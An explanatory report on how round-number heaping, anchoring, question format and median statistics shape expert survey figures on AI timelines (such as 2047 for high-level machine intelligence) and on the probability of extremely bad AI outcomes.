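# Round numbers, anchoring and question format in expert surveys of AI timelines and AI risk

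## What the surveys ask and where the headline numbers come from

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence ask researchers when machines will match or surpass people at work, and how likely the result is to be catastrophic. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, conducted by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Two figures from the 2023 round are widely cited. The first is a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outdo human workers at every task. The second is a median 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

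The year 2047 was calculated from respondents' answers, while the 5% is an answer respondents typed themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) explains that each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. For the risk figure, each respondent divided 100% among five possible outcomes, ranging from "extremely good", illustrated by fast-growing human flourishing, to "extremely bad", illustrated by human extinction. The median respondent put 5% on the worst outcome in the 2022 round, as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports, and again in 2023. The year 2047 looks more exact than 5%, but the answers used to calculate it may be just as round.

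### The surveys and the people who answered

Six surveys supply most of the evidence on how experts handle such questions. AI Impacts ran three, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the questions as identical across the rounds. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the other two. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 had domain experts debate their estimates with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has gathered forecasts from a standing group since 2025.

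| Survey | When | Who answered | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | Authors at leading AI conferences | 524 |
| AI Impacts 2022 | June to August 2022 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 738 |
| XPT | June to October 2022 | Superforecasters and domain experts | 169 |
| AI Impacts 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six AI publication venues | 2,778 |
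| LEAP | Monthly from 2025 | Experts from industry, academia and policy | 339 |

The 2023 sample is large, but it is only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methodology defends that rate by citing Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and expected around 10% for invitation lists above 20,000. The survey answers provide a more persuasive defence. If worried researchers had raised the risk figure by replying more often, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject should have given lower numbers. But those who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5% when asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Other kinds of bias in who replied are still possible (women, for example, took part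 at about two thirds of the base rate), but this result makes it hard to argue that the figure is high simply because worried researchers were more likely to respond.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of its questions, so fewer than 2,778 people are behind any single figure. The timing question on high-level machine intelligence drew 1,714 answers, and its counterpart on occupations drew 774. An average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so these smaller numbers don't mean that people skipped the awkward questions, as readers have sometimes assumed. Random assignment also allows AI Impacts to test whether the version of a question affects the answers. When two random groups get different versions, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the versions, since the groups are otherwise alike.

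The 2023 figures are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". LEAP has newer expert forecasts. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presented a wave of questions that included the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A later wave, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. These forecasts do not simply replace 2047 and 5%, because a different group of people answered questions about different events. Killing a tenth of humanity, for example, is a much lower threshold than extinction. Other recent surveys measure attitudes. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic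 risk*, reports one from November 2026 in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a view about policy, so it cannot be compared with a date or a probability.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still gives the older date of 2047 as the researchers' figure for high-level machine intelligence. It also attaches the wrong definition, under which a machine only has to match an ordinary person in most professions. That definition comes from an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, and the question researchers answered in 2023 was considerably more demanding.

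### What counts as human-level AI

Under the AI Impacts definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Because the definition covers every task, machines that wrote all the world's software but could not wire a house would not qualify. Respondents are told to set aside tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. HLMI could therefore have arrived even if hospitals still preferred human surgeons.

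Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the same idea put in terms of jobs. It arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation's work better and more cheaply than human workers. If machines could replace everyone except plumbers, FAOL would not yet have arrived. Before dating FAOL, respondents gave dates for the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then for a job they thought likely to be among the last automated.

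The 2023 survey put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL at 2116. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in all three rounds and say they do not know the cause. The gaps are surprising, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Anyone who quotes a single date for human-level AI from the 2023 survey has chosen one of two questions whose answers differ by about 70 years.

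### The two ways of asking when

Each timing question comes in two formats, and AI Impacts gave each respondent the same one throughout.

In the **fixed-probabilities format**, respondents estimate the number of years until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI.

In the **fixed-years format**, respondents estimate the probability of HLMI within set periods: 10 years, 20 years, and (for most milestones) 50 years.

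A respondent in the first group might type 10, 25 and 60 as numbers of years, while a respondent in the second might type 10, 40 and 80 as percentages. Both sets of numbers describe the same sort of belief, and a consistent forecaster could convert one into the other. In practice, the format changes the answers a good deal. In 2023, the fixed-years group put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047, which is 24 years after the survey, combines both groups' answers.

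### Medians, percentiles and curves

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the *mean* is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five people put the risk of disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the most worried person changes their answer from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to 21.6% but the median is still 5%.

Something similar happens in the real data. One of the 2023 questions asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question with an audience at Harvard. Both numbers are correct, but "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" is a poor summary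 of a group in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

A *percentile* marks a position in the same line of answers. With 100 answers in ascending order, the 25th percentile is roughly the 25th answer, and the median is the 50th percentile. AI Impacts used percentiles to test whether dropouts could have inflated the risk figure. If the least worried 5% of respondents had left before the end, and the least worried 5% of those who remained had skipped the final risk question, the true medians of the two sets of risk questions would lie at what are now the 47.5th and 45th percentiles. The answer at both positions is still 5%. This suggests that dropouts did not inflate the figure, and it also shows that a sizeable block of respondents answered exactly 5%.

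A *cumulative curve* gives, for each year, the probability that an event has happened by then. It can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090 has given three points on the curve, and the analyst has to fill in the rest. The 2023 survey's combined curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Grace and colleagues built it by averaging everyone's curves, so 2047 is not the median researcher's answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nevertheless calls it a "median estimate".

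### Rounding, anchoring and framing

*Heaping* is the clustering of answers on a few values, usually round ones, beyond what the underlying beliefs would produce. If a thousand researchers held beliefs spread smoothly between 1% and 20%, but nearly all of them typed 1, 5, 10 or 20, their answers would be heaped. Much of this comes from *digit preference*, a tendency to report numbers that end in certain digits, mostly 0 and 5. A person with digit preference who believes the answer is about 23 years will type 20 or 25.

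*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number the person has already seen. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% in the group that saw it stop at 65. Participants could see that the wheel had no connection to the United Nations, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A respondent to an AI survey who reads "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" in a question also sees numbers before giving an estimate.

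A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a change in how a question is put, when the thing being asked about stays the same. Anchoring, wording, order and answer format can all cause one. Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran the XPT, found extinction estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower in a group that saw examples of rare events and answered as "1-in-X" odds. The 70-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is a less certain case. It is a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event, but if respondents saw a real difference between automating tasks and automating occupations, at least part of the gap reflects different views about two separate events.

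### Three ways for a number to go astray

A researcher with a vague sense that the chance of HLMI will reach 50% somewhere between 22 and 28 years from now might type 25. Three things can make a published figure differ from that belief, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

We can tell that respondents are rounding if many of them answer 20, 25 or 30 and almost nobody answers 23 or 27. A single answer of 25 isn't enough to tell, since some people do mean 25.

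A researcher who gave a different timeline might have given answers that imply 35 years if the survey had listed dates and asked for percentages. We can't tell from one person's reply whether the question format changed the answer, so the evidence has to come from comparing random groups who answered different versions.

The analysis can distort survey results even when every reply reflects what the respondent believes. An analyst must fit a curve to each respondent's three points, then combine hundreds of curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. These are the easiest source of distortion to check, because an analyst can make the calls differently and run the same data again.

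The three can also be mistaken for one another. The difference between 17 and 34 years is probably mostly an effect of how the question was asked. But one group rounded years while the other rounded percentages, and the analysts had to fit curves to both sets of answers before comparing them, so some of the difference could in principle have come from the rounding or the curve fitting.

A result can also be distorted after it is calculated, when someone puts it into words. LEAP asked its panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. The report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was sure that about a quarter of colleagues would choose the "rapid" label could answer 23% while thinking rapid progress very unlikely. The Forecasting Research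 Institute restored the original question's wording after a reader's criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

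## Why people answer in round numbers, and how rounding is measured

Heaping first became a practical problem in censuses. People who aren't sure of their exact age are more likely to report 30 or 45 than 31 or 44, so a chart of the population by single year of age has spikes at the multiples of five. Births don't surge every fifth year, so the spikes must come from the reporting. Demographers have several indices for measuring them. George Chandler Whipple's is the most common and the simplest to compute, according to Rasul, Nasir and colleagues (2025), in *Quality of reported ages*. It compares the number of people who report an age ending in 0 or 5 with the number we would expect if nobody favoured those digits:

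> Whipple's index = 100 × (people reporting 25, 30, 35, … 60) ÷ (one fifth of all people reporting ages 23 to 62)

Eight of the 40 ages from 23 to 62 end in 0 or 5, so one fifth of people in that range would be expected to report one of those ages if nobody rounded. Suppose a census counts 40,000 people in the range and 11,200 report one of the eight round ages. One fifth of 40,000 is 8,000, so the index is 100 × 11,200 ÷ 8,000, or 140, which means round ages are 40% more common than expected. An index of 100 means no preference for 0 and 5, and an index below 100 means people avoided ages ending in those digits. The maximum, 500, means everyone reported a round age.

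The UN Statistics Division publishes the index for censuses around the world. It treats the index as a rough guide to the overall quality of a country's age data because it assumes that digit preference usually accompanies other inaccuracies. That assumption is reasonable for ages, which a careful person could look up, but much less obviously so for beliefs about the future, where a careful person may have no better answer than a round number.

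### Measuring heaps in probabilities

Whipple's index also has a technical problem when applied to probabilities. Starting at 23 puts each round age in the middle of a block of five, such as 25 in 23 to 27 and 30 in 28 to 32. The number of people alive changes slowly from one age to the next, so the round age should have about a fifth of the people in its block. That assumption fails for people's probabilities of unlikely events, which are concentrated near zero and quickly become less common at higher values.

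Suppose 1,000 people all report their beliefs honestly to the nearest percent, without favouring any digit. Of these, 300 say 0%, 560 give a number from 1% to 4%, 40 say 5%, 10 say 10%, and the other 90 give numbers that don't end in 0 or 5, such as 6% or 12%. There are 350 answers ending in 0 or 5, against an expected 200, so the index is 175, which wrongly suggests heavy rounding. Without the zeros, there are 50 such answers against an expected 140, so the index falls to 36, which wrongly suggests that people avoid round numbers.

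A better test compares each round number with its immediate neighbours. Even when beliefs cluster near zero, the number of people who believe 10% should be close to the numbers who believe 9% and 11%. If 9% gets 12 answers, 10% gets 10 and 11% gets 6, there is no sign of heaping. If the counts are 2, 180 and 1, it is hard to think of any set of beliefs that would produce them without rounding. The ratio between the counts exaggerates the size of the heap, though, because the people missing from 9% and 11% have presumably moved to 10%. The comparison also doesn't show how far people moved. Some of the 180 might have started at 9%, and others at 14%.

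When answers cover a wide range, counting final digits is often enough to measure rounding. *Does survey mode matter?*, a study of farm surveys in India, found that 64% of reported harvests ended in 0 or 5, compared with the 20% expected if final digits were evenly spread. Researchers can sometimes also check answers against records. *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions* (Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu, 2017) compared the mortgage balances that American households reported in a survey with balances from credit records, and found that the reported balances clustered at round numbers much more than the recorded ones. No such records exist for people's beliefs about the future, so researchers have to infer what a round probability means from indirect evidence.

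### Why people round

The most natural explanation for round answers is uncertainty. A person who thinks a probability is somewhere between 15% and 25% has no reason to say 19% instead of 20%. Gideon and colleagues report experimental support for this from Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2014), who found that people rounded more when the underlying answer was more uncertain.

A second explanation is that people use round numbers as approximations. If a friend says a drive takes 40 minutes, we hear "about 40" and don't consider the friend wrong if it takes 43, but we would expect "39 minutes" to be more exact. The linguist Manfred Krifka (2009) treats these approximate readings as a matter of strategic communication. On this account, a survey respondent who types 20% may have a fairly definite belief of 18% and be following the convention that 20 can stand for numbers near it. The rounding would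 then be only weak evidence that the respondent is in doubt.

Low effort could also produce round answers. Survey researchers use *satisficing* to mean giving a good-enough answer when the best answer would take more work. To test whether rounding is a form of satisficing, Gideon and colleagues scored answers to financial questions by the share of digits after the first that were trailing zeros. An answer of $3,000 scores 1, $3,230 scores 0.33 and $3,233 scores 0. Among 490 people who answered a web survey, those who spent longer on a question or consulted their financial records gave less rounded answers, as did people with better memory for events and people who enjoy thinking hard.

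Slower answers may be less rounded partly because looking up a bank statement takes time and supplies an exact figure. But the link with time held for every type of question in the study, including ones with no record to consult, such as the value of the respondent's home. Quantitative reasoning ability had no measurable relationship with rounding, which is some evidence against the idea that people round because the sums are hard. Gideon and colleagues also cite Holbrook and colleagues (2014), who looked at non-financial questions and found little evidence that people round more under conditions that encourage low effort.

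Experiments comparing ways of taking a survey mostly agree with the timing data. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* found that people gave fewer rounded numbers by text message than by voice, with no detectable difference between human and automated interviewers. Several of the questions were about things like the number of songs or apps on the respondent's phone, which someone texting could easily stop and check. *Video in Survey Interviews* similarly found that more people rounded at least once in a live video interview than in a web survey. So people seem to round less when they have the time and the means to be exact. It is less clear how much extra time would help with a question about the distant future, where there is nothing to check.

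In *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) asked people why they had rounded. In July 2024 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had households divide 100% among several ranges for inflation over the next year. Of the 2,972 households in the sample, 92% used only multiples of five. Respondents who had given round probabilities then saw a list of possible reasons, and 2,174 households picked a main one.

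| Main reason for rounding | Share of households |
|---|---|
| The round numbers were their actual expectations | 41% |
| To simplify the answer | 24% |
| Uncertain about the answer | 14% |
| To save time | 7% |
| Unfamiliar with probability or inflation | 6% |
| Another reason, or would rather not have answered | 8% |

Only one household in seven gave uncertainty as its main reason for rounding. But households that rounded more had more uncertain expectations, judging by how widely they spread their percentages across the inflation ranges. Oddly, people who said they rounded out of uncertainty were no more uncertain on this measure than everyone else. Dovern and Glas concede that people may not know why they rounded, or may have defended their numbers after the fact by calling them their real expectations. A simpler reason for caution about the 92% is that percentages that have to add up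 to 100 are easier to manage in fives and tens, whatever a person believes.

Glas and Hartmann (2022), whose work Dovern and Glas discuss, found that professional economic forecasters who rounded reported *less* uncertainty than those who didn't. They attribute this to rounders relying more on personal judgement and being overconfident in it. Among professionals, then, a round number doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of doubt, and an expert who answers "20%" could be quite sure of it.

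### Answers of 50%

Some round answers may not be estimates. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) recounts an argument by Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) that some people answer 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", which in everyday speech can mean "I really don't know". Used this way, 50% is a *focal answer*, and 0% and 100% can likewise mean a plain "no" and "yes". Kleinjans and van Soest found that people's tendency to answer 50% persists over time, which suggests that it is a habit for some of them.

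A large share of answers at 50% is hard to interpret. The Health and Retirement Study (HRS) interviews older Americans every two years and asks for the percent chance of events in their own lives and in the economy. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) reports that in the 2014 round, about a third of the answers on whether the stock market would rise over the next year were exactly 50%. Many of these respondents could have meant "I don't know", or they could have thought the market was about as likely to rise as to fall.

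Gouret told the two apart by checking each person's answers against each other. An American survey had asked people for the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund might be worth in a year, and then for the chance that it would be worth more than certain amounts. Someone who said the lowest possible value was $600 might next have to give the chance that the investment would be worth more than $500. A person with a definite belief should say something close to 100%, so an answer of 50% can't come from the same belief as the $600 minimum.

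By this test, at least 65% of the 50% answers carried no information. Gouret found that 50% answers made up at most 70% of all the uninformative ones, and the rest were mainly other multiples of 10 and 5. Dropping the 50% answers would therefore leave at least 30% of the uninformative answers in the data. The 65% figure probably doesn't apply to other surveys, because 50% was rarely a sensible reply to this question. For 70% of the respondents, the first amount was no higher than the minimum they had just given.

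Lillard and Willis (2001) suggested that people who answer 0, 50 or 100 have only a vague range of probabilities in mind and report whichever of the three is nearest to the probability that seems most likely to them. If that is right, we can still infer from an answer of 50% that the person leans towards neither extreme.

### Turning an answer into an interval

A single answer of 10% could mean exactly 10%, or about 10%, or not very likely. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, realised that a person's *other* answers help to narrow this down. Their method has three steps:

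1. Collect all the percentages a person gave in the survey, or all those on one topic.
2. Find the least round kind of number among them, and treat that as the person's rounding habit.
3. Replace each answer with a *rounding interval*, the range of beliefs that someone with that habit could have had in mind.

Two people who both answer 10% to the same question can mean different ranges. Suppose the first person's answers across the survey are 5%, 10% and 30%. Because this person answered 5% once, we can assume they would have rounded a belief of 14% to 15%, so their 10% means 7.5% to 12.5%. The second person's answers are 10%, 30% and 50%. Nothing suggests that this person rounds more finely than to the nearest 10, so their 10% means 5% to 15%.

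The full set of rules, as Ying (2017), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, an undergraduate thesis that replicated the work, lays them out, is:

| Least round answers the person gives | Width of the interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 100 | 50 points either side | 100 means 50 to 100 |
| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 25 points either side | 50 means 25 to 75 |
| Other multiples of 10 | 5 points either side | 10 means 5 to 15 |
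| Other multiples of 5 | 2.5 points either side | 10 means 7.5 to 12.5 |
| A number from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | None from 0 to 5 and 95 to 100; 2.5 points either side elsewhere | 2 means 2, and 10 means 7.5 to 12.5 |
| Any other number, such as 7 or 23 | None | 10 means 10 |

Intervals stop at 0 and 100, and a person who doesn't answer gets the whole range from 0 to 100.

These intervals can change what a study concludes. Giustinelli and colleagues give the example of two people who round to the nearest 25%. If one believes there is a 40% chance of living past 75 and the other believes 60%, both will report 50%. A researcher who finds that the second person works longer hours will wrongly rule out life expectancy as the reason. Rounding can also make nearly identical beliefs look far apart, since 37% is reported as 25% and 38% as 50%.

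A weakness of this method is that a person's apparent rounding habit depends on how many questions they answered. Ying applied the method to the HRS question about living to 75. When only the health questions were used to infer people's habits, 39% of the intervals were 5 points wide and 37% were 10 points wide. When all the questions were used, the shares were 59% and 17%. The intervals narrowed because people had more chances to give an answer ending in 5, not because they were more precise. A survey that asks each person only a few questions will therefore make people seem to round more coarsely than they do.

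### Finer at the ends than in the middle

Giustinelli and colleagues used much more data, combining seven rounds of the HRS from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. They divided the scale into a centre, from 25 to 75, and two tails. About half of the respondents used finer numbers in the tails than in the centre, and only about 5% did the opposite. The share with finer tails was 61% for questions about personal finances, 45% for health and 40% for the economy.

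Respondents gave answers such as 3% or 98% but almost never 43%. On every question, unround numbers between 26 and 74 made up at most 0.2% of the answers. Respondents also favored quarters. The two answers 25 and 75 were more common on every question than 35, 45, 55 and 65 put together. Shmueli (2005), in *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, found a similar pattern when Israelis rated their own health. Scores ending in 0 were rarer farther from the middle of the scale. Shmueli argued that simple rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 could not explain this, since it should affect every part of the scale equally.

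Giustinelli and colleagues' second claim is that rounding habits are stable. Between one round and the next, 41% to 44% of respondents stayed in the same rounding category, and about 80% stayed in the same one or moved to a neighbouring one. Much of this stability, which they call "remarkable", would happen by chance, because more than 70% of people fall into just two neighbouring categories (multiples of 10 and multiples of 5). If people's habits in 2002 had nothing to do with their habits in 2004, about 30% would still have landed in the same category and about 70% in the same or a neighbouring one. The actual figures were 41% and 79%, so habits do persist to some extent. Part of the movement between categories is probably noise, since a single answer of 15 is enough to change someone's category.

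Giustinelli and colleagues used these findings to revise the 2010 method. They infer each person's rounding habits separately for the tails and the centre, and they require at least two pieces of evidence before treating someone as a fine rounder, because an interval that is too narrow may miss the person's belief, while one that is too wide still contains it. For a person whose answers on personal finances are 5, 30, 60 and 85, they interpret "5" as 2.5 to 7.5 and "30" as 25 to 35. Under the old method, "30" would have meant 27.5 to 32.5.

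These findings suggest that people who usually answer in multiples of ten will more often give answers like 1%, 2% and 3% when asked about small risks. In the HRS, 7% of answers were unround numbers near 0% or 100% when respondents were asked whether they would have medical expenses of $8,000 or more in the next year, compared with fewer than 1% when they were asked whether mutual funds would rise in value. Better-educated respondents also rounded less, so researchers probably use even finer numbers.

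However, even finer rounding at the low end leaves a wide range in relative terms. An answer of 50% from someone who rounds to the nearest 10% covers 45% to 55%, and the top of that range is only about 1.2 times the bottom. An answer of 5% rounded to the nearest 5% covers 2.5% to 7.5%, and an answer of 1% rounded to the nearest 1% covers 0.5% to 1.5%, so in both cases the top is three times the bottom. An answer of 0% is even less precise, because when rounded to the nearest 1% it covers everything from impossible to 1 in 200, which is a very large range for a catastrophic risk.

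### What an analyst has to assume

Intervals are an example of what statisticians call coarse data. In the model developed by Heitjan and Rubin (1991), which Giustinelli and colleagues summarise, a researcher doesn't see the true value *x*. The researcher sees only a set *A* that contains it, such as "somewhere from 5% to 15%". The model's main assumption is *coarsening at random*:

> The probability of observing *A*, given that the true value is *x*, is the same for every *x* in *A*.

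In this example, a person who believes 6% has to be just as likely to end up in the "5% to 15%" group as a person who believes 10%. If so, the analyst can generally work from the intervals without modelling how people round.

Coarsening at random assumes that every belief within the range an answer stands for is equally likely to produce that answer, which can be false when people round differently. Suppose half of the respondents round to the nearest 5 and half to the nearest 10, and an analyst who can't tell them apart reads every "10" as 5% to 15%. Someone who believes 10% will always say 10, but someone who believes 6% will say 10 only if they round to tens, so their chance of saying 10 is one half. Sorting people by rounding habit, as Manski and Molinari do, removes this problem, but the habit itself may depend on the belief. If people who take a risk seriously give higher numbers and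 also choose them more carefully, coarsening at random fails even after the sorting.

Giustinelli and colleagues make no assumption about where in the interval a belief lies, so their results are ranges. If two people answer 10%, and their intervals are 5% to 15% and 7.5% to 12.5%, their average belief could be anywhere from 6.25% to 13.75%.

### When intervals miss the belief

Both versions of the method assume that the answer is a rounded estimate close to the person's belief. A 50% that means "I don't know" violates this assumption. If the person answered 5% to another question, the 2010 rules turn their "I don't know" into a belief between 47.5% and 52.5%, even though they gave no estimate. Gouret objects that one reasonably precise answer doesn't show that a person's other answers are precise. In a follow-up paper, *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, Gouret (2016)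 found very coarse rounding in a majority of the 50% answers and in many other multiples of 10.

Survey wording can also cause errors by suggesting particular numbers. Before the HRS questions in 2006, interviewers explained percentages with an example about the weather. According to the script that Ying reproduces, they said that someone who thinks rain is very unlikely might call it a 10% chance, and someone who thinks there is a very good chance might say 80%. A respondent who believes an event has a 2% chance could easily conclude that "very unlikely" means 10% and give that answer. Their interval would then be 7.5% to 12.5% or 5% to 15%, and neither contains 2%. We can't tell from the HRS answers how often this happened, because a heap at 10% would look the same whether people had rounded to it or picked it up from the interviewer, and there was no comparison group that heard a different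 example.

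## Round numbers in the AI surveys and what they do to medians and percentages

AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers to its 2023 survey online, so it would be easy to count how many researchers typed 5%, 6% or 7%. Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski published that count. Adamczewski's histograms show probabilities taken from the fitted curves, and fitting a curve smooths away much of the heaping at round numbers.

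The best substitute is the percentiles Adamczewski calculated from the raw answers. The rows in years come from the fixed-probabilities format, and the rows in percentages come from the fixed-years format.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 |
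| Years until a 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Years until a 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Chance of FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
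| Chance of FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Each of these 36 numbers is an answer that somebody typed, or a point between two such answers, so the table works as a small sample of the raw data. Thirty-two of them end in 0 or 5, and we would expect about seven if people had no digit preference. The numbers aren't independent, since each person gave three answers. Five of the numbers are 0%, which could be an honest answer about an event that seems very remote, but 27 of the other 31 are also round. The four exceptions (2 years, 7 years, 2% and 4%) are all below 10, which fits the HRS finding that people use finer numbers near the bottom of the scale.

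The answer of 7 years may reflect rounding, because seven years after 2023 is 2030. Some respondents typed a date such as 2033 when the question asked for a number of years, so they were clearly thinking in calendar years. Grace and colleagues converted these answers by subtracting 2023. An answer of 2050 therefore appears in the data as 27, which looks like an unusually careful estimate. Counting final digits in the cleaned data will miss this kind of rounding.

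Rounding also gets much coarser as the timelines get longer. A respondent who types 200 years probably didn't consider 190 or 210, and might just as easily have typed 150 or 250. The rounding interval would then be 100 years wide, longer than the 93 years between the survey and the date it published for FAOL.

### Answers of exactly 0% and 100%

At least half of the respondents who gave percentages for FAOL put a 0% chance on it within 10 years, and at least 15% put a 0% chance on it even within 50 years. Answers of 100% are common too. Adamczewski found that more than a quarter of respondents asked about retail salespeople gave a 100% chance that machines could do the job within 50 years.

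Respondents also give zeros on the risk questions. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 25% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 0%. A 0% answer can be a small probability rounded down, so this result doesn't show that a quarter of AI researchers see no risk. In its FAQ, AI Impacts accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and adds that this doesn't affect the median. That is correct, since those answers would still be among the lowest.

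Zeros in the XPT are harder to put down to whole-number rounding. Participants there could enter very small decimals, and some put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below one in a million. Seven others answered exactly 0. They may have thought extinction was impossible, or they may just have got tired of typing zeros after the decimal point. (The difference matters for some pooling formulas, in which a single exact zero can drag the whole group's estimate to zero.)

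Some extreme answers may not be estimates. Grace and colleagues asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, researcher effort and so on. They got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that people had misunderstood the question.

### The gap between 5% and 10%

The published summaries of the risk questions contain further evidence of heaping. In 2022 the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, so no more than half of the respondents answered above 5%. AI Impacts reports that 48% answered 10% or more, so at most about 2% gave an answer above 5% but below 10%.

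The same reasoning applies to the 2023 question on whether future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, and 47% of the 1,321 respondents answered 10% or above, so at most about 3%, or roughly 40 people, answered between 5% and 10%. It's hard to believe that so few AI researchers think the risk is around 7% or 8%. More likely, people with those beliefs typed 5% or 10%.

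Heaping isn't this strong in every survey. When Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, the medians for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. Medians of 27% and 16% would be very unlikely if nearly everyone had answered in multiples of five.

### How a median gets stuck

Suppose that 100 researchers answer a question about the risk of a catastrophe. These numbers are invented:

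| Answer | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

With 100 answers, the median is halfway between the 50th and the 51st. The 20 people who said 5% are in positions 36 to 55, so the median is 5%.

If four of the people at 5% become more worried and switch to 10%, the median doesn't change. If five switch, the 50th answer is 5% and the 51st is 10%, so the median is 7.5%. If six switch, the median is 10%. Six people out of 100 have then doubled the median with a fairly small change to their answers, while the mean has risen only from 11.8% to 12.1%.

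Conversely, opinion can change a lot without moving the median. If the ten people at 50% all drop to 5%, the median stays at 5%, even though the mean falls from 11.8% to 7.3% and the number of people at 10% or above falls from 45 to 35.

Something very like this happened between 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. But the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The results for the other four outcomes are also odd:

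| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

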